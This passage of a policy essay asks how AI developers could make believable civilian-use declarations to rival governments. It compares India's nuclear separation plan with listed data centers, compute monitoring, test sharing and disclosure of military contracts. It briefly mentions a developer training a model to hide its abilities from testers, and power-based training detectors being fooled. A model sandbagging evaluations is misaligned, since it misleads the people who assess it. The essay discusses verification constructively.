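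The strength of Duffy's argument depends on how much the punishment hurt Anthropic. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* argues that a company and the Pentagon should both be free to refuse a deal, and that only the "vindictive threats" were inappropriate. On this view, Anthropic's loss of its military business was an ordinary result of disagreement. Yang notes that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store after the ban and that Anthropic's revenue reportedly jumped. Other companies might conclude that they could defy the Pentagon without serious harm. But Anthropic had a popular product, plenty of other customers and the money for two lawsuits, and a smaller developer might have given in before anyone heard about the dispute.

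Both sides are partly right. Anthropic's limits are more convincing because it refused under threat. But since it was punished for refusing, other developers may now be afraid to object, which makes their silence less informative.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the Pentagon has pressed a developer to abandon one of its limits, and that a developer under such pressure would object publicly 60% of the time. If the rival hears no objection, it should lower its estimate to about 29%. If fear of punishment cuts the chance of a public objection to 10%, silence should lower the estimate only to about 47%. The estimate would stay at 50% in a country where no developer would dare to object, so in this example fear of punishment removes most, but not all, of the American advantage.

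American openness mainly helps the credibility of narrow promises, such as a ban on fully autonomous weapons, because a lawsuit, a leak or a resignation is more likely to expose a breach. For that kind of promise, an American developer still deserves a somewhat smaller discount than a Chinese one. Even with free courts, OpenAI and Google cannot truthfully call their models purely civilian.

Anthropic's policy may not reassure Beijing much. It left room for foreign intelligence work and cyberattacks, so a Chinese official could believe every word of it and still expect the Pentagon to use a model like Claude against China.

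## Ways to make a civilian-use declaration believable

OpenAI and Google are unlikely to give up their Pentagon contracts to reassure Beijing, and no Chinese developer can exempt itself from Chinese law, so any declaration they make has to be believable while those ties remain. A developer could separate its civilian work from its military work, promise something narrower than civilian use, let outsiders check its computers, or publish its military contracts. India separated its civilian reactors from its military nuclear program, and foreign suppliers agreed to sell it fuel while it was still making bombs.

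### India's listed reactors

India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Most of its reactors were therefore outside the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspections that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In July 2005 the United States agreed to work toward full civilian nuclear trade with India. In return, India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, declare the civilian ones to the IAEA and accept safeguards on them.

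In March 2006, the Indian government presented parliament with *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (Ministry of External Affairs, 2006). Under this plan, India would put 14 of its 22 thermal power reactors, counting those under construction, under safeguards by 2014, raising the safeguarded share of its thermal reactor capacity from 19% to 65%. Eight thermal reactors would stay outside safeguards, as would two fast breeder reactors, a type that can produce a lot of plutonium. In May, the prime minister gave parliament a follow-up, *India's final Nuclear Separation Plan* (Government of India, 2006), on which reactors India would list and when.

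The government admitted that separating civilian from military work would be difficult, because its weapons work had grown out of the power program and was "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme". It kept the right to decide which current and future facilities were civilian. It also excluded every facility in a "hub of strategic significance" from the civilian category, even if the facility normally did no strategic work.

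These rules gave India much discretion, but they also made the list easier to believe. Inspectors could visit a listed reactor without seeing a weapons site next door, so India had less reason to obstruct them. India also claimed only that certain reactors were peaceful, not its whole nuclear program, and the IAEA could check those reactors. India promised to keep the safeguards permanently, though it reserved the right to take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies failed.

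Critics of India's separation plan worried more about the facilities it left out than the ones it listed. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that, in experts' view, the credibility of a separation plan depends on the types of facility it covers as well as the number, since some are more likely to help a weapons program. By that standard, leaving out the breeder reactors was a serious gap. A decade later, Robertson and Carlson, in *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs*, found that the plan had produced three categories instead of two: military, civilian with safeguards, and civilian without them. The overlap between the three was not transparent, and some civilian facilities might still add to India's stock of weapons-usable material.

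### The uranium objection

A reactor can be entirely peaceful and still help a weapons program. India was short of uranium in 2006. If imported fuel ran the listed reactors, India could save its own uranium for the unlisted ones and use them to make plutonium for bombs. *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) estimated how much more weapons-grade plutonium the imports would allow India to make. Some supporters of the deal apparently saw this as an advantage. In July 2006 Rediff, an Indian news site, quoted an argument for listing as many reactors as possible to "conserve our native uranium fuel for weapons grade plutonium production".

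Tellis (2006), in *Atoms for War?*, replied that India had enough uranium for both purposes. He put its reserves at 78,000 metric tons and calculated that all of its reactors together would need no more than about 36,000 tons over their remaining lives, even if the eight unlisted thermal reactors devoted a quarter of their cores to weapons plutonium. Using the cores this way would yield enough plutonium for more than 2,000 extra weapons, but Tellis saw no sign that India wanted so many, since it was already producing much less plutonium than it could. He attributed the uranium shortage to slow mining and milling, which India was fixing.

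Tellis's figures are a good answer to the claim that India needed imported fuel to build a large arsenal eventually. They are less convincing about the next few years, because India still had to mine its uranium. As long as mining lagged, imported fuel could free some domestic uranium for weapons. Inspectors could not have settled this dispute, since both sides could agree that every listed reactor was peaceful.

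The same objection applies to AI chips. A Chinese cloud company could buy American processors, use them only for civilian customers, and so leave more Chinese-made processors for the PLA. The assurances that the US Commerce Department requires for Nvidia's H200 chips would all be true. How much this helped the PLA would depend on whether it was short of processors, and the small AI contracts the PLA publishes are not evidence that it needs many.

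### What could play the part of a reactor

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the IAEA's methods with possible AI counterparts one by one. For a civilian-use declaration, a listed model is a poor counterpart to a listed reactor, although it is the most obvious one. Careful accounting can reveal that someone has removed plutonium from a plant, but it can't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because the original is still there. The developer's staff are no easier to declare as civilian, because an engineer who improves the public model can use the same knowledge on a military project.

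A data center is a much better candidate for a civilian-use declaration than a model because it can't be copied, has a limited number of chips and is hard to move. A developer could list one building, keep military customers out of it and let inspectors monitor it. It could also follow India's example and choose a site far from any military base. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

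But listing a data center would let inspectors see only what happened inside it. A company could train a model there under inspection and then send a copy to an army. India's plan partly dealt with the equivalent problem by offering safeguards on some facilities that store or reprocess used fuel, so inspectors could follow some material after it left a reactor. Copies of a model would be much harder to follow, and impossible to follow once the developer had published the weights.

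A listed data center could still be useful to a company that limits its civilian-use claim to the service it runs there. A foreign hospital or bank might care a great deal that its data never passes through a building with military customers. A rival military would care less, because it worries about what the model can do for the other side, wherever the model runs.

### Government-only models

Some developers already separate military and civilian versions of their models. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov for agencies that handle classified information. Anthropic said these models refused less often when working with classified material and understood intelligence and defense documents better. ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI introduced that January, was a more limited separation. US agencies could run it in their own Microsoft cloud, but it used GPT-4o, which the public was already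 using.

A "government-only" model can be a different model from the public one, or just a copy of the same model that the public cannot use. Hickey suggests that outsiders could distinguish civilian from military AI more easily if the military models were clearly specialized. ChatGPT Gov was not clearly specialized. Claude Gov came closer, since it reads documents well and refuses less often, but it is still a general-purpose model.

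Separate versions do help with record-keeping. A developer with a distinct military version can say which model it supplied, under which policy and on which network. Such records would make it easier to investigate an accident, such as a commercial AI agent breaking into a foreign network, and would help prevent confusion like that over Claude's refusals in the Anthropic case.

A government-only model confirms that the developer has a military customer, and the civilian version may still contribute to the military one. If Anthropic makes its commercial model better at planning, it can put the same improvement into the next Claude Gov. Beijing could reasonably treat the commercial research as research that the military will get later. Anthropic could prevent this only by keeping its best methods out of the military version, and the Pentagon is very unlikely to accept that, because it wants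 the newest models.

### Promising conduct

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could agree on what they will not do with technologies in the dead zone, where inspectors need more access than states will grant. States would then watch for the effects of prohibited uses instead of limiting what a rival can build or own. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 offers some precedent. It banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession, and states could learn that an army had used gas without inspecting chemical plants.

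In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to claim that any AI model was civilian. American and Chinese forces could keep using AI for intelligence, logistics and even targeting without contradicting the statement, so military ties do not discredit it. Each side also has a strong reason to keep the promise, because a mistaken launch could destroy its own country, and this shared interest is probably better evidence of sincerity than the statement's wording.

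The drawback, which Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge but think may be tolerable when the alternative is no agreement, is that states can respond to a breach only after the damage is done. This is much less tolerable in nuclear weapons than in most other uses of AI. The damage also might not reveal the breach, because a missile that a computer launched looks the same as one that a president ordered. A government could also commit a breach without deciding to, if its leaders came to approve whatever the system recommended because they had only minutes to decide.

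A promise not to let AI agents attack hospitals or civilian power grids would fit Vaynman and Volpe's idea better. The victims would notice an attack, and the harm might be limited enough for the two governments to respond without going to war. The governments would still have to work out who was responsible, which is often difficult in cyberspace. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described in November 2026 seems harder to monitor than either promise, because it covers far more decisions.

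Governments are better placed than developers to make such promises. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, whereas the Pentagon can see that use and controls it. A promise from the US government would also remove the worry that Washington might overrule an honest company, though the government could still break its promise.

### Checks on computing

Most recent proposals for checking AI agreements focus on data centers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say a verifier has to confirm that the operator has described its declared uses of computing accurately, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centers. They describe six sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence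 work. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start fairly soon. The technical methods need much more research, and a determined state could probably get around them today.

Baker and colleagues include a possible rule that would restrict frontier models specialized for military purposes, for instance by limiting the weapons data in their training. But their methods are for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and they warn that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military tasks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has a similar limitation. It proposes that a data center account for enough of its chips' activity that the remaining computing time is too short for a forbidden training run. This could work for a run that takes months, but an officer who asks a finished model to summarize a report needs very little computing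 time.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would also cover smaller jobs. It would sit on the data center's external connections and record a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that goes in or out, while the operator kept the data itself. Later, a verifier would pick some of the hashes and ask the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where a computer could check it without showing it to the verifier. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one misreported record.

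That result applies only to false records. Suppose an operator keeps accurate records and 0.1% of its requests come from military planners. Every hash would match, so the verifier would have to recognize a military request from its content, and many would look like ordinary office work. If only one in twenty were recognizable, a figure chosen for illustration, the same 3,200 checks would have only about a 15% chance of finding one. The verifier would need about 64,000 checks to raise that chance back to 96%. Cankaya and colleagues leave open how to decide whether an accurately declared workload complies with the rules.

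Identifying the type of workload does not solve this problem. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that uses readings from the chips to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). It is highly accurate if nobody tampers with the readings. Detection based on power measurements is easier to fool. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested five non-training workloads with a similar rhythm of power use to training, including inference requests arriving in regular pulses. All three detection rules classified each workload as training at least 97% of the time. Two of the rules also missed about half the samples from one real type of training.

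Even a perfect classifier could show only whether a data center was training a model or running one, and hospitals, banks and armies do both. The purpose depends on who wants the result and what they do with it, so the verifier would need information about the customer. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) left the detection of forbidden uses such as military research to future work.

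The scheme proposed by Harack and colleagues comes closest to checking purpose. An operator would declare in advance which model it will run, which topics it will allow and which categories of users it will serve. A verifier could check a random sample of the exchanges against that declaration. The rule about users seems the most useful for a civilian claim, because it is easier to classify a user's account than their intention. It would still fail if a military unit used a contractor's account. Harack and colleagues think nobody could verify rules for data centers today, but it should be possible after about five years of serious work. They are much more pessimistic about AI in weapons.

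Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that a state could eventually show that its civilian computing serves civilian purposes. The state would use confidential computing, which lets two parties run a program they have both inspected without either seeing the other's private data. Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated a version of this. Harack doubts that the current technology would withstand a serious attack by the United States or China. A better version could show that an operator had followed an agreed rule, but the two governments would first have to turn "civilian purposes" into a rule that a computer could check.

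Other governments would also have to worry about computers outside the monitoring scheme. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and concludes that finding hidden computing is the first task to fail as the necessary facilities get smaller. Satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. An army could do a lot of work with a finished model on far fewer chips. Monitoring devices for chips have the same limitation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests installing them in military data centers as well, but they could not reveal anything about a building that had none.

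### Sharing test results

Hickey proposes a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after a treaty that let states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Under the digital version, governments would test one another's models using standard evaluations and red-teaming, in which experts search for dangerous behavior that the standard tests might miss. Allies would probably go first. The United States and China could begin with less sensitive subjects and use the results to build some trust.

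Disclosing test results for models that are already public would do a government little harm, but a rival would also learn little from them, since anyone can test those models. The rival wants to know about the military versions, and governments would want to keep those results secret. Hickey gives the example of a model that can detect the movements of a mobile nuclear missile launcher. If a government disclosed this capability, its rival would know to hide its launchers better.

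Test results are evidence of what a model can do, but not of how it is used. A high score on finding software vulnerabilities would not show whether the developer's customers repair those vulnerabilities or exploit them. A low score would be more reassuring if a rival could be sure that the developer had not trained the model to hide its abilities. Shared testing therefore seems more useful for reducing surprise about dangerous capabilities than for supporting a claim that a model is for civilian use.

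### Publishing military contracts

A developer could also disclose its military ties instead of denying them. A rival has much less reason to doubt a company that reports three military customers than one that reports none, because few developers would invent army contracts. Some small Chinese suppliers do exaggerate their military business, but an admission from a large developer with foreign customers is usually much better evidence than a denial.

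A developer that lists its military contracts proves only that those contracts exist, and a rival will want to know what is missing. The developer could disclose a harmless contract for payroll software to make the list look honest, and leave out a contract for targeting. But giving a list is risky for a dishonest developer, because one leaked document could show that it was incomplete. The rival could also compare the list with the awards that the military publishes, which might reveal an omission even without a leak.

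Since the early 1990s, governments have reported their imports and exports of conventional weapons to a voluntary United Nations register, so anyone can compare the buyer's account with the seller's. China stopped reporting for several years after the United States included its arms sales to Taiwan. A similar register for military AI contracts could also fail for political reasons, but it would not require anyone to inspect a model.

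The strongest argument against disclosure is that rival governments would punish it. If DeepSeek published a contract with the PLA, the Pentagon would have a reason to put the company on the 1260H list. Beijing could use an American developer's list of military contracts to choose targets for sanctions or hacking. Honest companies would then be worse off than those that hid their contracts. Governments could reduce this problem by treating a hidden contract more severely than a disclosed one, but they are unlikely to ignore a disclosed contract.

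Secrecy laws are another obstacle, because a company cannot lawfully publish the details of classified work. A Chinese developer could face even greater risk for discussing its work for the PLA. Developers might still be able to disclose that a contract exists, its date and the broad type of work. The Pentagon did roughly this in May 2026 when it announced which companies would put models on its classified networks. A rival would learn that a developer worked with the military, but not whether its model was summarizing personnel files or helping to plan an attack.

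Disclosure seems worth attempting for American developers. Their main military ties are already public, so they have little to lose by putting them in one regularly updated list, and the contract terms would be new information. The case is weaker for a Chinese developer with no PLA contracts, because publishing an empty list would amount to a denial.

### One declaration in four forms

Suppose a developer serves a model to companies from one data center and supplies the same model to its country's armed forces under a separate contract. It wants to send a rival government a true and believable declaration. The table shows how four versions of the declaration would address the rival's possible reasons for doubt.

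| Declaration | The developer may be lying | It may not know | Its government may overrule it | It may change its mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This model is civilian" | No clear test | Serious doubt | Unanswered | Unanswered |
| "This facility serves no military customer" | Inspectors could check | Resellers and false accounts remain | Continued checks might reveal it | Continued checks might reveal it |
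| "This model is not used for this task" | Hard to check before harm occurs | Serious doubt if the developer can't see the use | Less doubt if the government also promises | Depends on the cost of breaking the promise |
| "These are our military contracts" | Omissions are the main risk | Little doubt about direct contracts | No promise to overrule | Updates could show new contracts |

"This model is civilian" would be false for this developer if "civilian" means that no army uses the model. If it means only that the developer originally built the model for companies, the statement may be true, but the rival learns almost nothing about the model's current use. Inspectors could not resolve this ambiguity. A developer without military contracts would have a stronger basis for the statement, but it would still have to account for every reseller and, if it had published the weights, every download.

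The declaration "This facility serves no military customer" is the closest equivalent to an Indian reactor on the list. Inspectors could regularly compare customer accounts with traffic records. If the government ordered the developer to serve the army from that building, the developer would have to falsify its records, expel the inspectors or let them see the change. An expulsion would be a useful warning. But the rival would have to accept that the same model was working for the army somewhere else, so this declaration would be better at reassuring foreign customers than foreign militaries.

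The credibility of the claim "this model is not used for this task" depends heavily on the task. If the task is launching nuclear weapons, both governments have strong reasons to mean it, and neither needs to give up its other military uses. If the task is choosing targets without human approval, the developer may be unable to check whether the promise is kept, and an army at war may have strong reasons to break it. The developer should not make this promise alone unless it can monitor the use. Its government could join in making the promise, which would at least put the responsibility on the people who give the orders.

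A declaration that lists the developer's military contracts requires the least trust from a rival, because the developer isn't denying that the armed forces use its model. The developer knows what it has signed, although it may not know about every contractor that resells its product. The list can't show what the government will demand next year, so the developer should date it and update it on a fixed schedule. If the developer missed an update, the rival would know to start asking questions, although the lapse wouldn't prove that the developer had taken on secret work.
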